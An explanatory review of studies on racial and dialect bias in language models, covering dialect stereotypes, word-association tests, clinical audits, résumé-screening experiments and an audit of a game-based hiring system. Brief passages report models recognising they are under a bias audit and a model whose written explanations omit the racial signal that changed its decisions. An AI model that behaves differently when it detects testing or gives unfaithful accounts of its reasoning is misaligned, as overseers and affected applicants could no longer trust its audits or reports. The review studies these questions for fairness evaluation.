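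There is little evidence on newer models. The 2025 version of the story study analyses the same 2023 outputs, and current models use different stock names, such as Elara and Elias, so the 2023 percentages may no longer hold. Two medical studies show the problem outside American fiction. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, researchers had GPT-3.5 invent 250 British patients and ran their names through software that estimates ethnicity. The software classified 74.4% as White British, exactly the census share, but none as Black or as belonging to any of the Asian groups. A newer, smaller GPT-4 model used so few different names that the software could not produce an estimate. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared Chinese models and found that Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to under-represent ethnic minorities in clinical cases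 written for teaching.

Image generators also have to depict someone when a prompt, such as one for a picture of a surgeon, leaves race unstated. Shieh and colleagues cite earlier research in which image models, like the story models, exaggerated real-world under-representation. Adding race to the prompt changes who appears but does not guarantee variety. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people who use generative AI, one participant asked ChatGPT for a Christmas graphic of Black women and repeatedly got the same type of Black woman. This single account does not establish how common the problem is.

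### What a dialect triggers

A writer's dialect can imply race without any mention of it. To study how people react to dialects, sociolinguists use the *matched guise* technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into mainstream English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They inserted each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". For a word *x*, the measure is in essence

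association with the dialect = average of log [P(*x* after African American English) ÷ P(*x* after mainstream English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version of a tweet and 1% after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. Because Black and White users often write about different things, the researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets and found broadly the same results.

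Researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five that Americans chose for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the prompt named African Americans, the models' associations were much more favourable. The leading associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive for the named group but all negative for the dialect.

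The dialect also shifted the models' simulated decisions. The average score across 84 occupations was −0.046, which (with natural logarithms) means that a job was about 4.5% less probable after African American English than after mainstream English. The effect was small on average but varied by occupation. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with the dialect, and cook, soldier and guard were among the most. In mock trials where a single text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for mainstream English. When the prompt specified first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively.

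These percentages show that dialect alone can change a model's output, but they do not estimate outcomes in real courts, which do not decide cases from a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors could adequately explain the results. Models also produced stronger stereotypes in response to texts with more features of African American English.

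### Why post-training changed one kind of stereotype and not the other

The same researchers examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They scored the favourability of each model's leading adjectives from −2 to 2. The score rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for African Americans named outright. For speakers of the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between overt and hidden stereotypes grew because the overt ones became more favourable while the hidden ones showed no clear change. The comparison does not support the suggestion, made in some summaries of the study, that human feedback made the hidden stereotypes worse.

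The researchers think developers removed the racism they could recognise. People who filter training data or rate answers know that a sentence insulting Black people is racist. They rarely see the same sentence in two dialects, so they have little chance to notice that the model judges the writers differently. The common datasets of human ratings contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This explanation fits the results well, but it is still an inference because the study didn't test whether adding such examples would weaken the hidden stereotypes.

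Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the African American English version of each tweet the ratings it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between its ratings of the two versions narrowed for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence but widened for intelligence, articulation and several other traits. Training directly on dialect pairs is evidently not a simple fix, at least for a small model.

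### Dialect results on newer models

The penalty for African American English has persisted. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The figures below are differences in the share of "yes" answers, averaged across the models.

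| Question | African American English minus mainstream English, percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The two largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. Törnberg marked the dialect with spellings such as "gon'" and dropped the final "g" from "-ing", which many readers would also find informal from a White writer. Without a set of informal texts in mainstream English, the experiment cannot separate a penalty for the dialect from a penalty for informality. This problem is less serious for anger and toxicity, since the two versions of each message had the same content. The gap on professional tone ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points across models.

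Kondapally and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model on the 2,019 tweet pairs from the 2024 study. Each model rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they rated African American English less favorably on nearly every trait, but most of the gaps were small to moderate. The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect size rose by about half. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them, so a test that scores texts individually could understate the disparity.

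Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the side-by-side gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Kondapally and her co-authors present this as contradicting the 2024 finding that mentioning race openly produces favourable answers. But the two results are compatible, because the earlier study named African Americans, whereas the later one told the model that a tweet was in "AAVE", the dialect's abbreviation. Post-training may have taught models to describe a racial group favourably without teaching them anything about the status of its dialect.

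Models also tend to answer in mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them treated a mainstream continuation as more predictable, even after a passage in African American English. The models differed more when forced to choose between two continuations. After a passage in the dialect, Phi-4 picked the mainstream option 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked the dialect option 63.4% of the time. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), models that could identify features of the dialect still replied overwhelmingly in a mainstream register. The prompt for those replies did not mention dialect. This default is not necessarily harmful, since there is evidence that speakers trust a chatbot less when it uses their dialect.

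### When names and dialect point in opposite directions

Törnberg ran a second experiment with the same 19 models, changing only the first name in 211 short biographies. Every model rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3 percentage points on average. The dialect experiment had produced a 31-point penalty on the same question. He suggests that developers have overcorrected for the comparison outsiders check most often, between names such as Lakisha and Emily. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

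Other ratings in the name experiment still disfavoured Black names. Models were 6 points less likely to call someone self-disciplined if the person had a Black name. This gap appeared in 18 of 19 models and was statistically significant in seven. Models were only about 1 point more likely to call the person aggressive, and that increase was significant in just one model. The agreement in direction across models is more notable than the size of these effects.

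### Word associations in models that pass direct tests

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. Bai and colleagues adapted it for language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared in the journal *PNAS* the following year under a different title. Their prompt lists pleasant and unpleasant words in random order and tells the model to write "White" or "Black" after each one, with no other text. The score is

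share of pleasant words paired with White + share of unpleasant words paired with Black − 1

Bai and her co-authors found significant bias on 15 of 21 stereotypes, covering race, gender, religion and health, in models that showed little bias when asked directly. They measured bias by having models pair words with social groups. A model that pairs six of eight pleasant words with White and seven of eight unpleasant words with Black scores 0.75 + 0.875 − 1 = 0.625. Random pairing scores near 0, and fully stereotyped pairing scores 1.

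In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without *reasoning*. A model using reasoning writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then the score with it.

| Words paired with White or Black | GPT-4.1, then o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
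|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant or unpleasant | 1.00, 0.23 | 1.00, 0.66 | 0.89, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Innocent or guilty | 1.00, 0.09 | 0.98, 0.16 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Harmless objects or weapons | 0.60, 0.33 | 0.52, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.14 |

The original result therefore persists in newer models without reasoning, and shrinks sharply with reasoning in two of the four families. The comparison is cleanest for Claude because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Reasoning did not weaken associations between non-social words, such as the association of "cause" with unpleasant things. Apsel and Jones think that reasoning may let a model apply values from post-training, which would explain why the effect is confined to social stereotypes. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports a small demonstration consistent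 with this, in which ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias when asked how its word pairings might be wrong.

The test format makes extreme scores such as 1.00 more likely. Given two kinds of word and two labels, a model may simply match each kind to one label, which produces a score of either 1 or −1. A score near 1 means that the model almost always sorts in the stereotyped direction, but it does not measure how much the association would affect a decision that involved other information.

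### Whether associations predict decisions

Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested whether associations carry over into decisions, using ten models in a medical setting. The average association score for race was 0.61, and reasoning did not significantly reduce bias. Models with stronger associations in a given prompt were also significantly more likely to make the stereotyped choice in a matching decision, which the researchers interpret as associations turning into discriminatory care.

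However, the decisions they used had little in common with patient care. In one, the model wrote short profiles of a White patient and a Black patient and then had to choose which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". It had no medical facts beyond those it had just invented, and the wording encouraged it to give each patient a different label. In the paired test, some of the same words appeared in both tasks. If a model pairs "submissive" with a woman's name in a list and then assigns her the "submissive" role in an operation, the two tasks are arguably measuring the same thing.

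In the name experiment, the models that rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined also rated them as more hireable, on the same biographies. So an unfavourable association can coexist with a favourable judgement, probably because post-training affects the two differently. Word tests are a reasonable way to find stereotypes worth investigating, but researchers have to vary race in the decision task itself to learn whether a hospital's or an employer's system disadvantages anyone.

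### Clinical cases that state the patient's race

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. They gave each patient 32 different social identities while holding the clinical details constant, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. Like a correspondence audit, this design directly tests for disparate treatment.

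The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The largest reported difference was by sexuality and gender identity, not race. The models recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labelled as high-income.

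The models sent some groups, including Black patients, to urgent care more often, so the results do not show a simple denial of care. This could help a patient whom a doctor might otherwise dismiss, or could expose someone to an unnecessary procedure. Because the clinical details were identical, when two recommendations differed, at least one was probably less suitable, but the disparity alone does not show which.

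Discredited medical claims in the training data may be one reason models change their recommendations when a patient's race is stated. *Same child, different risk* cites a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences. Doctors may sometimes have good reasons to consider a patient's background, so developers cannot solve the problem by making answers identical across races.

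Some tests of language models on medical tasks have found no racial disparity. *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* compared discharge instructions that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B wrote for patients of different races. Neither the positivity nor the subjectivity of the language differed significantly by race in any model. These measures capture tone, so they could miss differences in the treatment recommended.

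*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026) compared answers to pairs of questions about end-of-life care that differed only in the patient's identity. Graders judged that 91% of the answers should have been the same for both patients, yet most pairs differed in content while keeping a similar structure. Some of that difference may be noise, since a language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. A fair estimate of the effect of identity would subtract this variation.

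## How language models judge job applicants with Black and White names

Researchers who change only the name on a job application have found some language models that favour White applicants, some that favour Black applicants, and some that treat the two alike. The experiments differ in the names used, the generation of model tested, and the output requested (a similarity score, a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking). These differences explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

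### What "85.1% of tests" counts

The starkest result against Black applicants comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which reported that three models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%.

The three were *embedding models*, which do not write answers. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 résumés, embedded them along with 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and ranked the résumés by their similarity to each description. For lists scaled to a length of one, the score is

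similarity = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ

where the *r*s are the résumé's numbers and the *d*s are the job description's. Résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from the wrong one. Scores that close together leave room for a name to change the ranking, especially among copies of the same résumé.

For each model and occupation, the researchers took the top 10% of résumés for every job description and tested whether White and Black names appeared equally often. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests. White names were favored in 85.1% of them, or about 23. The exact tally is unclear because the other two published shares, 8.6% favoring Black names and 6.3% showing no significant difference, do not correspond to whole numbers of tests. Every statistically significant gap counts equally, even a small one.

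The 85.1% is therefore the share of tests that significantly favored White names, not how often White applicants won. In their account for general readers, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) invite that misreading by writing that Black men's résumés were "selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. White men's names had a significant advantage in all 27 tests, but many Black men could still have reached the top 10%.

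In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data to measure the size of the gaps. They focused on one model, GritLM, and on White and Black men, the pair with the largest disparities in the original study. When GritLM picked the top 50 résumés, the average impact ratio was 0.763, slightly below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55.4% of screening scenarios and below 0.666 in 20.7%.

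Those figures look less dramatic when compared with chance. The researchers always divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, so any uneven split, including one that favours Black men, gives a ratio below 1. If a coin flip decided each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81, falling below 0.8 about 48% of the time and below 0.666 about 12% of the time. This benchmark is rough, because the top 50 can contain the same résumé under many names, which would make chance splits more even. The typical tilt in a single shortlist still seems moderate, but the worst cases were severe, with a ratio as low as 0.042.

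The choice of names is a bigger problem. Wilson and Caliskan picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of web text as the Black names, to mirror the relative sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, and the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

The 85.1% figure thus mixes race with how often a name appears in a model's training data. The same mixture might well occur when employers use these systems, so the result has some practical relevance, but it is weak evidence that the models respond to race itself. The frequency counts are also rough because the White names included May and Hope, and a text search for those also finds the month and the ordinary word.

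### Ratings of real teaching applications

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found the opposite pattern with models that write answers. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. They changed names, titles and pronouns to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random.

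Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, rated the versions from 1 to 5. They generally gave Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher ratings than White ones, and women higher ratings than men. The differences were small fractions of a standard deviation, and were smallest for the two Mistral models.

In further tests with GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. The disparities also remained much the same when they replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, which suggests that the model was not just matching teachers to pupils by race.

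### A reversal between older and newer models

Gao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison across models, testing each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" for candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black names. This gap is nearly identical to the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues measured among large US employers.

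Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

McNemar's test uses only the *discordant pairs*, in which one candidate advances and the other does not. The table shows three of the models. For Llama and Gemma, the split between White and Black names is calculated from the published total and gap.

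| Model | Discordant pairs | Only the White name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | White minus Black, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,643 | about 1,460 | about 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 547 | about 193 | about 354 | −0.67 |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12%. McNemar's test gives

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

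which is far above the 3.84 needed for significance.

The size of a gap depends on how often changing the name changes the decision and how strongly those changes favor one group. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap in the study, although its discordant pairs (those where the name changed the decision) split only about 1.5 to 1, compared with 2.15 to 1 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its gap is larger because the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs rather than 6%. A model could have a gap of zero while thousands of its decisions depended on the name, as long as the changes cancelled out.

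### Does post-training explain the reversal?

Gao and his co-authors suggest that post-training first left the White advantage in place, then pushed models towards Black names, and later brought some of them back towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black names by a statistically insignificant 0.14. Models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, as would be expected if a single change in training affected both.

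The idea that the bias changed direction between model generations is tentative. The evidence for an earlier preference for White names comes from only one model, in the GPT-3.5 family. In the teaching study, however, GPT-3.5 and some other models from 2023 rated Black applicants higher than White ones. If the direction had simply changed between generations, those older models should have favoured White names there too.

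It is unclear why the findings on GPT-3.5 conflict. Gaebler and colleagues asked the model to summarise each candidate before rating them, but this doesn't explain the conflict, because the pattern persisted without the summary. The studies also differ in the job, the form of the answer and whether the applicants were real or invented, and they may have used different releases of GPT-3.5, any of which could contribute to the conflict.

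GPT-3.5 had already gone through post-training with human feedback, so post-training alone cannot be the full explanation. The hypothesis must be that developers changed how they did post-training after 2023. They also changed the training text and the sizes of their models in those years. Llama 3.3 70B, released four months after Llama 3.1 8B, is nearly nine times as large and shows no significant racial gap.

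A direct test of this explanation would compare how one model judges the same pairs of candidates before and after post-training. Gao and colleagues compared only finished models, so their results are consistent with the explanation but do not rule out others.

### How realistic instructions change the gap

Even for a single model, the gap depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple screening task that used information technology résumés and instructions not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

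Adding details about Meta to the prompt raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. For the 10% test, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.

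Every significant racial gap favoured Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but deleting it from the prompts left gaps of similar size. Every prompt also contained an instruction not to discriminate, so their experiment cannot show whether these instructions reduced the gaps or helped to cause them.

The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias, so an employer who checked them for discrimination would have missed it. In one setting, changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

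The researchers also removed the names and instead listed membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Models still favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges differ in more than the race of their students, but a further experiment suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

That experiment changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers compared average activations for texts about Black and White people, and treated the difference as a direction, *u*, that represents race. They then moved every activation *v* to a neutral midpoint, *b*, along that direction:

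new *v* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

This method cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. It also shrank the college gap, even though the researchers had derived the direction from separate texts unrelated to those colleges. General ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually do not have.

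### Whether the better-qualified candidate wins

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose when one candidate is clearly better, which a gap between identical candidates does not show. They took real job advertisements, had Claude or Gemini write a résumé that met the requirements, and then added or removed one, two or three relevant qualifications to create pairs with a known right answer. The models could choose either candidate or call a tie. Each range below gives the lower and higher scores across the two sets of résumés.

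| Model | Picks the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most errors were unjustified ties. The median model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors. Models were correct less often on real résumés posted online, by 9 percentage points on average, so the table probably overstates how accurate they would be in actual hiring.

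The researchers also created pairs of equally qualified candidates and added signals of race and gender. When the models had to choose between them, several picked Black candidates more often than White ones and women more often than men, though the pattern varied by job. GPT-5 was close to even. Castleman and her co-authors suggest that efforts to reduce bias may have gone too far, letting demographic signals override qualifications.

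In their other results, where the candidates were not equally qualified, the models overrated people of different races and genders at similar rates. The bias therefore looks more like a tie-breaker than a preference strong enough to outweigh a better résumé. A tie-breaker can still decide many outcomes when hundreds of applicants have similar qualifications.

### Audits of newer models

The audit of the newest models found even smaller gaps. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of 36 planned comparisons by race or gender remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

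In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092). They shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often, but the interval runs from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often, so the difference is consistent with zero. For these applications and this prompt, at least, that interval rules out gaps close to the 2 and 3 points at the extremes of the 14-model study.

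But the prompts were minimal and left out the company details that had produced large gaps in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks. Judging by those experiments, older models would also show almost no gap on a plain prompt. The newest models might still show a gap under more realistic instructions.

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether models recognise that they are being audited. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. Both results were just as common when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were trying to hide racial preferences in particular. The models may have ranked the applications equal simply because they were otherwise identical and the instructions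 allowed ties.

The researchers therefore relied on groups of candidates with varied qualifications, which the models described as bias tests only 2% of the time. In those groups, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 ranking positions, so the order of the applications may have mattered as much as any demographic difference in the study.

Although it was published in November 2026, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues) tested five older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Each model estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés under 12 combinations of gender and racial or ethnic group. The average estimate was about 1% to 3% higher for men than for women in every combination of model and assigned recruiter role, while racial differences were less consistent across models. A model that favours women for interviews could therefore still suggest lower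 salaries for them, and the same may be true of a racial group it favours.

### What a name experiment cannot establish

Names carry associations with class, age and familiarity as well as race, and randomly assigning names does not show which association caused a difference in the model's judgments. Using many names helps, but Black and White names may still differ in average social class no matter how many a researcher includes.

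It's also unclear whether models read "White" names as White. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each application was meant to represent. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions in only 8% of cases, mostly answering that they could not tell. Those versions contained affiliations as well as names, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of names. Gaebler and colleagues found recognition above 90% in most cases. Even so, some comparisons of Black and White names may be closer to comparisons of Black applicants with applicants whose race is unstated.

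Testing a résumé with no name can help show whether a model raises or lowers its scores in response to a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named and nameless résumés and found that some models gave lower scores to résumés with racially distinctive names, while others gave them higher scores. One model lowered its scores for an underqualified candidate's résumé whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. The usual comparison between Black and White names would miss such a shared effect.

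An audit that reports one figure for all Black applicants could miss a penalty for Black men if Black women have an advantage. Keita and her co-authors cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Wilson and Caliskan also found much larger disadvantages for Black men than for Black women.

The applications are often artificial. Gao and his co-authors invented their candidates, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so their thousands of requests provide little evidence of how results vary between kinds of applicant. Small mistakes in assigning names can also create a gap. In one follow-up, Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points. The penalty fell to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

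Test settings also affect the results. The 14-model study used a single prompt with reasoning switched off, and several of its models were small and inexpensive. Employers may well choose cheap models, but results for them do not automatically apply to larger ones. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names dropped from 0.075 points to 0.009. This test was small and exploratory, but its result agrees with the effect of reasoning that Karvonen and Marks found with the simpler of their realistic prompts.

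An experiment that swaps names would find no disparity in any system that deletes names before scoring. Gaebler and his colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals of race or gender from real teaching applications, but the differences in how often GPT-3.5 recommended each racial group barely changed. Race was still partly predictable from the remaining text of the résumés and transcripts. The differences could reflect applicants' qualifications, the model's use of proxies for race, or both, and swapping names cannot distinguish between these explanations.

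## What the records of a deployed hiring system show

A hiring system's own records can show which real applicants get through once employers use it, which name experiments cannot. The most detailed set so far is the one Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. The system passes the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled, but about one position in ten shows adverse impact on Black applicants when each is analyzed separately.

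### From a game to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that the company designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Software turned each person's play into numbers, which the models scored without using names, résumés or race.

To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked the employer to have at least 50 current employees in that role play the same games. It used their results as examples of good candidates and compared them with profiles from its own database of past players. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, so a high score meant that an applicant played like those employees. Employers influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees played.

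Each applicant received a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and one below it meant "do not recommend", although some employers used three or five bands instead. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants to the average position. Bommasani and his co-authors treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and applications made in between reused the same results.

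### What the vendor did to prevent disparities

pymetrics said publicly that it took fairness more seriously than the law required of a software vendor. It advertised that it would "proactively debias" each of its algorithms (pymetrics, 2023), and it had earlier paid outside researchers to check the claim. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) reports the results of an audit led by Christo Wilson, who is not the Wilson of the résumé studies, at Northeastern University in the summer of 2020. A later article, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), describes the method in more detail.

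For every model, pymetrics assembled a test group of past players who had reported their race and gender, typically more than 10,000 people with equal proportions from each group. The company's data scientists searched for the combination of game features that predicted well with the least disparity, then tested the model on this group. A model could be used only if the lowest group's pass rate was more than 0.8 of the highest group's at both the 50th and 70th percentile cut-offs. If no model qualified, the company went back to the employer to choose different employees, or gave up.

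The auditors read the source code and the working files for seven completed models, one of them with its full data. They confirmed that the code calculated the ratio correctly and that the models did not take race or gender as an input. They also tried to trick the system with doctored training data, for example by over-representing White men among the model employees. The software either failed to produce an acceptable model or found one that passed anyway. Pymetrics filled gaps in players' game data with the median for all players. This was a possible flaw because Black players had more gaps than other groups, but better methods of filling them barely changed the impact ratios.

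Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed their audit. The company funded the work through a university grant, which it paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable results. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the later article but did not write or alter the results. These protections are reasonable, and the audit seems to be good evidence for what it tested.

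The auditors tested how pymetrics built its models, but did not examine whether the real applicants for a particular job passed at similar rates. They had agreed with the company not to question the use of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or review the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

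### How pooling hides a disparity, or creates one

Researchers at pymetrics had analyzed data from real applicants and reported no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues reached the same result when they pooled every application. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

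An invented example with two jobs shows how a pooled ratio can mislead:

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Warehouse | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.78 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The finance job shows adverse impact on Black applicants, and the warehouse job shows it on White applicants. Both gaps are statistically significant (*z* is about 2.9 and 3.5). Combining the two jobs gives an impact ratio of 1, but a Black applicant who wants to work in finance gains nothing from the higher selection rate for Black applicants at the warehouse.

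Only four positions at pymetrics showed adverse impact on White applicants, so full reversals like this were not the main pattern there. But pooling can hide a disparity without reversing it. If the warehouse advances 70% of both groups, the pooled rates are 50% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.83. The finance job still has a ratio of 0.60, but combining it with a job that has no disparity raises the pooled ratio enough to pass.

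Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that exists in none of them, so employers have as much reason as applicants to want separate figures for each job. Suppose 40% of applicants from each group advance for the finance job and 80% for the warehouse job. If 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the finance job, 80 of 100 White applicants apply for the warehouse job, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 48% for Black applicants and 72% for White applicants. That is a ratio of 0.67, even though both groups advance at the same rate within each job.

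The company's own fairness guide, which Wilson and colleagues quote, instructs staff to select the data for one position and location, calculate the ratios, and then repeat the steps for every other combination. The company's written procedure therefore already included the per-position standard that Bommasani and his co-authors apply. New York City's rules for bias audits, by contrast, let a vendor pool data from several employers.

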